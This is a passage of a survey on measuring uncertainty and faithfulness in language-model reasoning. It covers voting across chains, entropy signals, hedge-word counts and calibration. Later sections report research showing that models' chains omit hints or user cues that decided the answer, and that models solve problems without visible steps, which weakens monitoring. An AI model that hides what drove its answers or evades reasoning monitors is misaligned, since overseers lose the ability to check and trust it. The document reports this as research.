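The user can choose between two guarantees. *No-false* coverage means that, with probability 1 − α, the output contains no wrong claims. *No-miss* coverage means that it contains every correct claim, possibly with some wrong ones. No-miss avoids empty outputs but gives up the protection against errors that most users would want from such a filter.

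### When the new questions differ from the old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which ordinary changes can break. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics and factual questions, using the older kind of filter that treats each claim separately. When they calibrated the filter for Qwen3-4B's responses with 50 examples written by GPT-4, the share of fully correct responses could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed far more correct claims. A new model version may therefore need a new calibration set, which people may have to check.

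They also replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones that another model had written. Correctness dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Putting the same share of false claims into the calibration set brought correctness back to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty responses. In practice, nobody knows the right share beforehand. When the calibration set contained too few false claims, the filter still fell far short of its target.

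They also found that, on the biographies, small entailment classifiers scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using such classifiers could reduce the computation both kinds of method need, and scoring accounts for nearly all of ARES's computation. But these classifiers compared claims with a reference text, and they may do worse at judging whether an algebra step follows from the one before.

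## Agreement between sampled chains and doubt across a whole chain

Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter rates a claim as risky if few of the model's other responses contain it. An older method, self-consistency, applies the same idea to final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a way to get better answers:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning.
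2. Sample several chains instead of always taking the likeliest token.
3. Return the commonest final answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

The votes also provide a confidence:

agreement = chains that give the commonest answer / chains sampled

If seven of ten chains for the running example end in x = 14 and three in x = 21/4, the method answers 14 with confidence 0.7. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the method's premise, which is that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers.

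### When the chains share a mistake

Sampled chains often make the same error. A chain that misreads 2/5 as 3/5 and makes no other mistake gives x = 21/4. If the model tends to misread the fraction this way, nine of ten chains can agree on 21/4.

Suppose each chain is right 70% of the time and nine of ten agree. If the errors are independent, the odds that the nine are right are at least (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

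Now suppose the questions come in two kinds. On three quarters of them, each chain is right with probability 0.9. On the rest, the wording invites one misreading, so each chain gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. A chain is still right 70% of the time overall. But nine out of ten chains are just as likely to agree on the second kind of question as on the first, so the answer they share has only a 75% chance of being right. That chance would still be 75% if 90 of 100 chains agreed. Sampling more chains gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but doesn't settle whether the answer is true.

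Real models show the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with correctness in twelve settings. The rank correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Asking a second model helps less than expected, because models from different providers share confident errors.

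*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier work on errors that the model repeats in all fifteen samples. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but these with only 0.46. The second score is probably below chance because samples vary somewhat for many right answers, which makes those answers look less certain than the repeated errors. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent, so self-consistency may work less well for reasoning models than for the models of 2022.

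Voting can make answers worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a single chain is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many chains is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA-Diamond problems for two small models. For a Llama model, the answers with the highest agreement between chains were less accurate than those with the lowest.

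The probability of the answer token doesn't reveal the problem either. In a sample of 2,560 chains, the average entropy was 0.22 per token over the whole chain but only 0.05 at the answer, where the median was zero. The model was as confident in the answers of dissenting chains as in those of the majority. The chain has probably determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the uncertainty is in which chain the model samples.

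### Combining votes with stated confidence

Del and colleagues tested whether a few chains are enough if each one also states a confidence. They sampled ten chains per question from three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks, then calculated what one would have learned from one, two, five or eight of them. Their combined score is

confidence = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence of the chains that gave the commonest answer

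Suppose three of five chains end in x = 14, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agreement is 0.6, the average confidence is 0.8, and the combined score is 0.7. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, 1 chain | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 chains | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
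| Agreement, 2 chains | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 chains | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 chains | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 chains | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence across two chains worked better than using either signal alone across eight. Needing fewer chains saves a lot of compute with reasoning models, whose chains could run to 60,000 tokens in this study. The combination probably helps because two chains either agree or don't, so agreement alone gives the same score to the many questions on which they agree, while stated confidence can rank them. The exact weights given to the two signals hardly mattered.

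The gain in mathematics is partly due to AIME, an American competition that supplied only 60 questions. On those questions, the combined score from two chains had an AUROC 0.23 higher than one chain's stated confidence. The gain was 0.07 and 0.09 on the two larger mathematics sets, close to the 0.06 in the other subjects.

The group also compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b at matched token budgets. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, which fits the finding that reasoning concentrates errors.

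### Agreement on the reasoning as well as the answer

Chains can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question is which city is home to a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four outputs from a small reasoning model answered New York, but their chains identified different companies, including Ogilvy and Smith Barney. The answer was wrong, and a vote would have given it a confidence of 0.75.

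Their method, RACE, takes one main output and five sampled ones. First, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B cuts each chain down to the steps that the answer needs. RACE then adds up four scores, each of which is higher when the answer is more doubtful:

- **Disagreement in the reasoning.** A natural language inference model estimates how strongly each sampled chain contradicts each step of the main chain. RACE averages this over the samples and gives more weight to steps that the answer draws on, judging by attention weights.
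- **Disagreement in the answers.** This is a variant of semantic entropy that counts a group of answers for less if they are only loosely similar.
- **Poor fit between reasoning and answers.** The main chain goes back into the extraction model as context, and RACE measures the average token entropy as that model reads each sampled answer.
- **Stray content.** This is the share of names and other entities in the full chain that do not appear in the shortened one.

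The first score is based on contradictions, so it should not penalize two valid derivations for being different, as can happen when one resamples a single step and compares meanings.

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions with seven reasoning models. It beat the best earlier method in 27 of 28 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.06 AUROC. With QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, for example, RACE scored 0.810 and the best earlier method scored 0.782. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.803 and RACE scored 0.774.

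Disagreement in the reasoning contributed the most. Removing it lowered the HotpotQA scores by 0.02 to 0.03, while removing any of the others usually lowered them by less than 0.01. Stray content was nearly useless alone, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57. The shortening step also matters a great deal. Without it, comparing the raw chains for contradictions gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, probably because long exploratory text contains many passages that look like conflicts.

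Producing the five extra outputs in parallel increased response time by about 40%, and RACE's own calculations brought the total increase to 49%. Computation increased by more than that because the model writes six outputs. All the questions were short and factual, and a language model graded the answers, so the results may not carry over to long mathematical chains.

### How doubt moves through one chain

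Another approach, which takes less compute, is to sample from points inside a single chain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* introduced this method, which Cochran reran. After each step, the model finishes the solution five times, each in at most 150 tokens, and a program computes the entropy of the five answers. This entropy measures uncertainty about the final answer, not whether the latest step is right.

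Suppose that before step 1 of the running example, three of the five completions give x = 14 and two give x = 21/4. The entropy is then 0.67. If the split is four to one after step 1, the entropy falls to 0.50, and if all five agree after step 2, it falls to 0. This chain is monotone by the study's definition, because the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

On 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B, 221 chains were monotone and 68.8% of them were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. Three more runs with different random seeds gave smaller gaps, from 5 to 14 points. On the full GSM8K test set, accuracy was 93.2% for monotone chains and 81.7% for the rest, and on 500 MATH problems it was 63.7% and 30.4%. Many monotone chains are still wrong. If the model has just miscopied the fraction, all five completions may reach x = 21/4, and the entropy then drops to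 zero because of the mistake.

Cochran's rerun with the same model confirmed the effect, with gaps of 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH. But for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 17 of 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of 500 MATH chains were monotone. Its chains are long, so the entropy has more chances to rise, and the 600-token limit cut many of them off. The number of rises was a more robust measure and predicted correctness for all four models on both benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88.8% with no rises to 47.1% with three or more.

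The original study also concluded that the total drop in entropy doesn't predict correctness. Cochran reproduced this in the one setting the study had measured, but on MATH the same model's entropy drop had a clear rank correlation of 0.41 with correctness. He also found that the entropy after the last step separated right from wrong answers better than the monotone flag did in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this advantage is built in, because he graded the majority answer of the same five completions used to compute the entropy. In one check where he graded the chain's own answer instead, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, still above 0.66 for the number of rises and 0.54 for the flag.

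Where the chain ends up seems to matter more than how steadily it gets there. Measuring entropy after the last step is similar to taking a small vote, but the five answers share every earlier step, including any mistakes, while separate chains share only the question and the model. The method uses fewer tokens, roughly 1,500 per question compared with 12,000 for a vote among forty chains. A vote among three to five full chains could do slightly better, according to the original study.

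Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, predict whether an answer is right without drawing extra samples. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token in three ways: the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the quantity p(1 − p) for the chosen token, and how sensitive its probability is to small changes in the model's parameters. They take each measure for both the next token and the final answer, which gives six curves. They summarise each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line, and train a simple classifier on the resulting 30 numbers.

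| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA (logic puzzles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The headline AUROC of 0.807 comes from the smallest of the five models, and the same model's score on the logic puzzles was close to chance. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, so a program could stop a bad chain early. Grünefeld and colleagues also report an improvement over the 0.70 of the graph classifier described earlier, but the two numbers measure different things, because that classifier detected wrong steps and this one predicts wrong answers.

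It is less clear which shape marks a wrong chain. According to the paper's abstract, doubt falls more steeply and less linearly in correct chains, but the discussion section links a steeper and more linear slope to wrong ones. The detailed results vary by model and measure, which partly explains the conflict. Most measures fell less over wrong chains, but for the two reasoning models, the parameter-sensitivity measure for the next token fell faster over them. The decline was more linear over correct chains for Llama 3.1 and over wrong chains for the reasoning models. A classifier therefore has to learn the pattern for each model. *ERR+* (2026) found sharper drops in next-token entropy in the correct chains of reasoning models on competition problems, which agrees with the abstract.

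### Words of doubt and words of checking

Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, use only the words. Their program counts expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and expressions of checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back":

hedge-to-verify ratio = expressions of doubt / (expressions of checking + 1)

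A chain with two "maybe"s has a ratio of 2 if it contains no checks and 1 if it contains one check. A chain without expressions of doubt has a ratio of 0. The program builds a separate word list for each model from 90 unlabelled chains. The full SelfDoubt score puts the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and combines them, so the score is higher when there is less unresolved doubt and when stated confidence is higher.

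The test covered seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four models supplied their full chains, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) supplied summaries. Of the 5,455 answers, 1,384 came with no expressions of doubt, and 96.1% of those were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. The share of answers with no expressions of doubt ranged from 53% for Claude to under 1% for Gemini.

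Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 apparent errors among these answers and found that only 8 were real, with most of the rest due to faulty grading. They didn't recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, so the error rate of 0.58% is probably too low.

For all answers, the average AUROC was:

| Method | Full chains | Summaries | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDoubt | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
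| Length of the chain + stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.757 | 0.720 | 0.741 |

SelfDoubt beats semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. Its lead over a baseline that combines chain length with stated confidence is not statistically significant, and on summaries it does slightly worse than that baseline. Some of the signal may come from easy questions producing short chains with little room for doubt.

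The program accepts every answer that contains no expressions of doubt, and any others that score above the model's average. This accepted 71% of the answers, and 90% of those were right. If a model had learned to avoid words like "maybe", its answers would pass the first test without being any more accurate. Pandey and colleagues did not check for this.

### Stated confidence and rereading the chain

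SelfDoubt and Del and colleagues' score both rely on the model's stated confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well calibrated that confidence is in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on easy benchmarks, but mainly because their accuracy there was high enough to roughly match their stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, all four were right less than 40% of the time and were poorly calibrated.

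The group then varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it barely improved accuracy and made calibration worse. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning raised their confidence, o3-mini's more than Claude's.

Mei and colleagues also tried a remedy they call introspective uncertainty quantification. In a fresh session, the model reads the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer, and states a new confidence without changing the answer. They used three prompts:

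- a neutral one that asks for a confidence in the earlier answer;
- one that tells the model to find flaws in the reasoning;
- one that also tells it to find flaws, but hides the earlier confidence.

In one case, a model dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On rereading, it identified that the reasoning relied on biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

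On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse and the two critical prompts improved it, with the largest improvement on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. For models that hide their chains, the researchers asked for the reasoning as part of the reply, so in the second session these models may have reread an account written for the user instead of the hidden chain.

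Calibration may have improved here without any gain in discrimination, because a prompt that asks for flaws can simply lower every confidence. Del and colleagues' results support this explanation. When the model reread its chain and checked each step, the AUROC was 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in other sciences and 0.715 in the humanities. Asking for a confidence along with the answer gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700. Rereading with attention to expressions of doubt did worst, at 0.676, 0.720 and 0.680, so the model used those expressions less well than SelfDoubt's word counts might suggest. In their tests, using the extra computation to generate a second chain worked better than using it to reread the first.

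## Whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer

A chain of reasoning is faithful to the degree that its steps are the ones that produced the answer. Several of the methods above assume that the steps are faithful. Multiplying step confidences, for example, makes sense only if the model reached x = 14 through the steps it wrote. A model could write the same steps even if it had already determined the answer before writing them.

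Researchers can rarely observe how a large model reached an answer, so they infer it from behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) test whether what a model writes is consistent with how it answers related questions. They treat this consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so failing a test is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than passing one is of faithfulness.

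### Checking an argument and explaining an answer

Checking whether an argument is sound doesn't require a faithful chain:

1. Whether a claim follows from its premises depends only on what the claims mean.
2. A checker has the claims and the question in front of it.
3. Its verdict therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the chain, or why.

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If every premise is true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, even if the model got it from a partly memorized textbook rather than from the written steps.

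Estimating the model's own doubt from its steps requires more:

1. The model's doubt about an answer depends on whatever produced that answer.
2. Step confidences measure how sure the model was of the text it wrote.
3. They therefore measure its doubt about the answer only if the answer came from that text.

The model might recognise the equation in the running example, settle on 14 and only then write the correct chain of steps. A solver will rightly accept every step. But if the model gives each of the three steps a confidence of 0.9, their product, 0.73, estimates the chance that the derivation has no errors. It does not measure the model's confidence in 14, which the model would have answered whatever steps it wrote.

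A chain can also be unsound and still end in the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter. A checker should reject this argument, but that doesn't make the answer wrong. Any doubt about the 16 is irrelevant to the answer, because the model didn't use that value. An unsound chain can still be faithful, as when a model tests one number, jumps to a general rule and writes exactly that. The paper's definition of faithfulness would exclude this case, because it requires correct reasoning as well as an accurate account.

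Finally, a chain can omit the fact that decided the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor thinks x = 5, and the model writes the faulty chain without mentioning the professor. Because 5 is wrong, the chain must contain a false premise or an invalid step, and a good enough checker can find it. An estimate of the model's uncertainty has no such safeguard, because the model's confidence came from the professor's opinion. If the question is a matter of judgement, such as which of two policies is better, a one-sided argument may contain no error for a checker to find.

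There are two exceptions to this division. A checker that only compares steps with one another will pass a chain whose facts the model chose to fit its answer, so it also needs a source to check the facts against. A score that has correlated with correctness in the past can predict right answers even when the chain is unfaithful, as the hedge-to-verify ratio does, but that correlation may not hold for a new model or a new kind of question.

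Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, provide some evidence that faithfulness and correctness are separate. They used a graph of premises to measure how much a model's prediction of the answer depends on earlier steps that don't support it:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / (dependence on other steps + dependence on premises)

In five open-weight models, answers with a higher score also had higher token entropy, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but the score had no consistent link to whether the answer was right. Part of the correlation with entropy may be built in, because if the premises already make an answer certain, the other steps can't add much.

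### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours some other option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.
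4. Check whether the chain mentions the hint.

If the question influenced the answer only through the written chain, a hint that never appears in the chain could not change the answer. The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) uses this reasoning to explain the earliest hint experiments, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues.

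Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, because any short text omits most of the computation behind an answer. In some models, more than half of the flagged chains passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often with larger computing budgets, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. The objection is reasonable for small details, but a hint that changed the answer matters for estimating the model's doubt.

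Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a harder version on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They replaced the professor with information about the user's views, such as a political leaning, and asked about contested matters like a county's vote on resettling refugees. The information came either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. A judge model then looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user. The main measure was

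unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those chains record the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the user's view from raw material. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence for seven models and widened it for four. A second judge model reproduced the main findings but found more recorded decisions for every model, so the exact rates depend on the judge.

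The group also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and estimate how much each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, and seeing the chain along with the answer raised it by at most 0.02. The questions were matters of judgement, where checking the argument would be least likely to reveal the influence.

### Asking the question both ways round

Hint tests detect only the influence that researchers planted. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints, by asking pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that answers No to both has contradicted itself, although each chain of reasoning may look fine on its own.

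One example compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. The reasoning in the chain shown in the paper was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

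The dataset had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards Yes or No on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
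| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better, although the strict threshold misses weaker leanings. Rewording a question can also change which facts a model recalls, which could explain the results without unfaithful reasoning. This explanation is possible for about half of the unfaithful pairs, where only the stated facts changed. It can't explain a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, where the model cited the same facts but argued differently.

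The group also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The chain contained no such examination. When the group showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, the model classified it as invalid.

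Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting bad answers than for confirming good ones. This is sensible advice for a reader who has only judged a chain plausible. It is too pessimistic if a proof assistant has verified every step and the translation into formal language is accurate, because the answer is then correct however the model found it.

### Editing a step

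Another approach is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this method to experiments that cut chains short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains with correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the running example, this would mean replacing 2/5 with 3/5 in the correct chain and seeing whether the model answers 21/4 or still answers 14.

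The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The answer depended more on the written steps when the questions were harder. Planted false statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The edits to GSM8K, unlike the others, were changes to numbers, but this doesn't explain the difference.

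On easy questions, then, multiplying step confidences can make an answer look much less certain than it is, because most errors in the written steps don't affect the answer. But planted errors may affect the answer less than the model's own errors do. A model that miscopies a fraction, for example, may keep misreading it.

A right answer after an edit is also hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the written step, which suggests an unfaithful chain, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu's judge model couldn't reliably tell these cases apart. It classified between 4% and 89% of the recovered answers as "ignored", depending on its prompt. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed on fewer planted errors, possibly because it had learned to check its work. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) adds that chains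 are redundant, so a model can recover the answer from other steps even if the edited one was important.

*Measuring and Curing Reasoning Rigidity* (2026) reports how often individual steps were necessary for the answer in 16 frontier models. Steps were necessary less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, but 54% of the time in Gemini 2.5 Pro on GSM8K. The main tests were GSM8K and judging the sentiment of a sentence. Strong models can probably do both without written steps, so low figures are unsurprising.

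*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by changing the model's internal state at a step instead of its text. The researchers choose each change to lead to a specific different answer. For example, if they replace the internal state for 2/5 with the one for 3/5, a model that relies on the step should answer 21/4 rather than some other wrong answer.

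### Resampling from each step

Edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Resampling avoids this by letting the model continue many times from each point in its own chain.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare the answers that follow a sentence with the answers that follow when the model writes something different in its place:

importance = Σ p ln(p/q)

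Here p is the share of continuations that reach each answer without the sentence, q is the share with it, and the sum runs over the answers. Suppose 90% of continuations reach x = 14 with the sentence and 50% without it, and the rest reach x = 21/4. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the sentence made no difference to these shares, the importance would be 0.

One study generated 100 continuations for each sentence in 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, probably because the calculations mostly follow from the plan. The method takes a lot of computation, since an average solution had 144 sentences and so needed about 14,400 continuations. Models also tend to restate an idea after its sentence is removed, so *Thought Branches* (2025)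 resamples a sentence until its content no longer appears and counts how many rounds this takes.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility Is Not Interpretability*, used 50 continuations per step from small Qwen3 models to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare, especially on GSM8K, but almost every chain for an AIME problem had at least one. In one chain, two similar sentences raised the possibility of an earlier mistake. One had no effect, while the other exposed a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read only the text were far from reliable at identifying the steps that mattered.

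The paper also reports that, with reasoning mode on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved such problems before it starts writing. But each continuation contains its own written reasoning, so the model may still need those steps to reach the correct answer.

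Resampling has a clear advantage over step confidences for estimating uncertainty. It measures how the model's answers vary when it continues from a given point in its reasoning, as Cochran's entropy readings do, so it doesn't assume that the written steps explain the answer.

### Whether hard problems force a model to use its steps

Barez and colleagues argue that a written chain of reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's answer, partly because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes information along many paths at once, while a chain describes a single sequence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, one path estimated the sum while others worked on the calculation, but the model described the ordinary method of carrying digits. Models have also improved on some tasks when given meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning, so part of the benefit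 of a chain may come from the extra computation rather than its content.

The opposing argument is that a model has to use its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes Emmons and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards and reasoning that computes it. Repeating a professor's answer given as a hint takes no computation, so hint tests mostly examine reasoning that a model can leave out.

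METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

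This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If a model writes that it saw a sum in a dream and then works it out correctly, its chain counts as faithful because it contains the steps that produced the answer. Under a stricter definition that requires the model to mention the clue, even the hard clues produced unfaithful chains. The relaxed definition is more relevant to carrying uncertainty forward, which requires the steps that produced the answer but not an accurate account of where they came from. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

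Jia and Mu's results support the same argument, because planted errors affected the answer more often on harder tasks. The Putnam solutions are a partial counterexample, since some models reached right answers to very hard problems through steps that didn't justify them. On hard problems, a model may have to write down the calculations it needs but not the justification for a guess.

The difficulty at which a model needs written steps also rises as models improve. *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for previously tested models was about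 six minutes. Clues that forced models to write out their reasoning in 2025 may therefore no longer do so.

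## What current reasoning models let users inspect

Most of the methods described so far were developed on open-weight models, where researchers can read the raw chain and often the numbers the model computed to produce it. The strongest commercial models return much less. Developers use them through an API (application programming interface) that returns an answer and a few other fields, and the contents of those fields determine which methods an outsider can use.

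### What comes back beside the answer

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude's responses have "thinking blocks" before the answer. Any readable text in a block is a summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return the summary by default. Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, leave the text empty unless the developer asks for it.

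Each block also has a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer can't read it but sends it back with the next message, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety and returns that part only in encrypted form. Claude may skip the reasoning on an easy question, and then there is no block.

OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens, which it says can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Developers get a summary of the reasoning only if they ask for one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. OpenAI returns the reasoning itself as "reasoning items", which a program can pass to the next request but can't read.

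According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini's responses contain "thought steps" with an encrypted signature, which is always present, and an optional summary, which may be empty if the model did little reasoning. *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese version of the guide, says the API returns only the final answer unless the developer turns summaries on. For its cloud service, Google also warns that a model may return no thoughts even when the developer has requested them. Google's *Thinking* says Agent Studio users can see the "full thinking process", but later describes the same panel as showing a summary.

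These pages mostly cover Gemini 3. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to all paying developers on 10 November 2026. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* shows that the new model uses the same interface, so it presumably returns the same two fields.

| | Claude | OpenAI's models | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw chain | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request (by default on older models) | On request | On request, may be empty |
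| Encrypted reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the hidden chain | Included in the count of output tokens | Separate count | Separate count |
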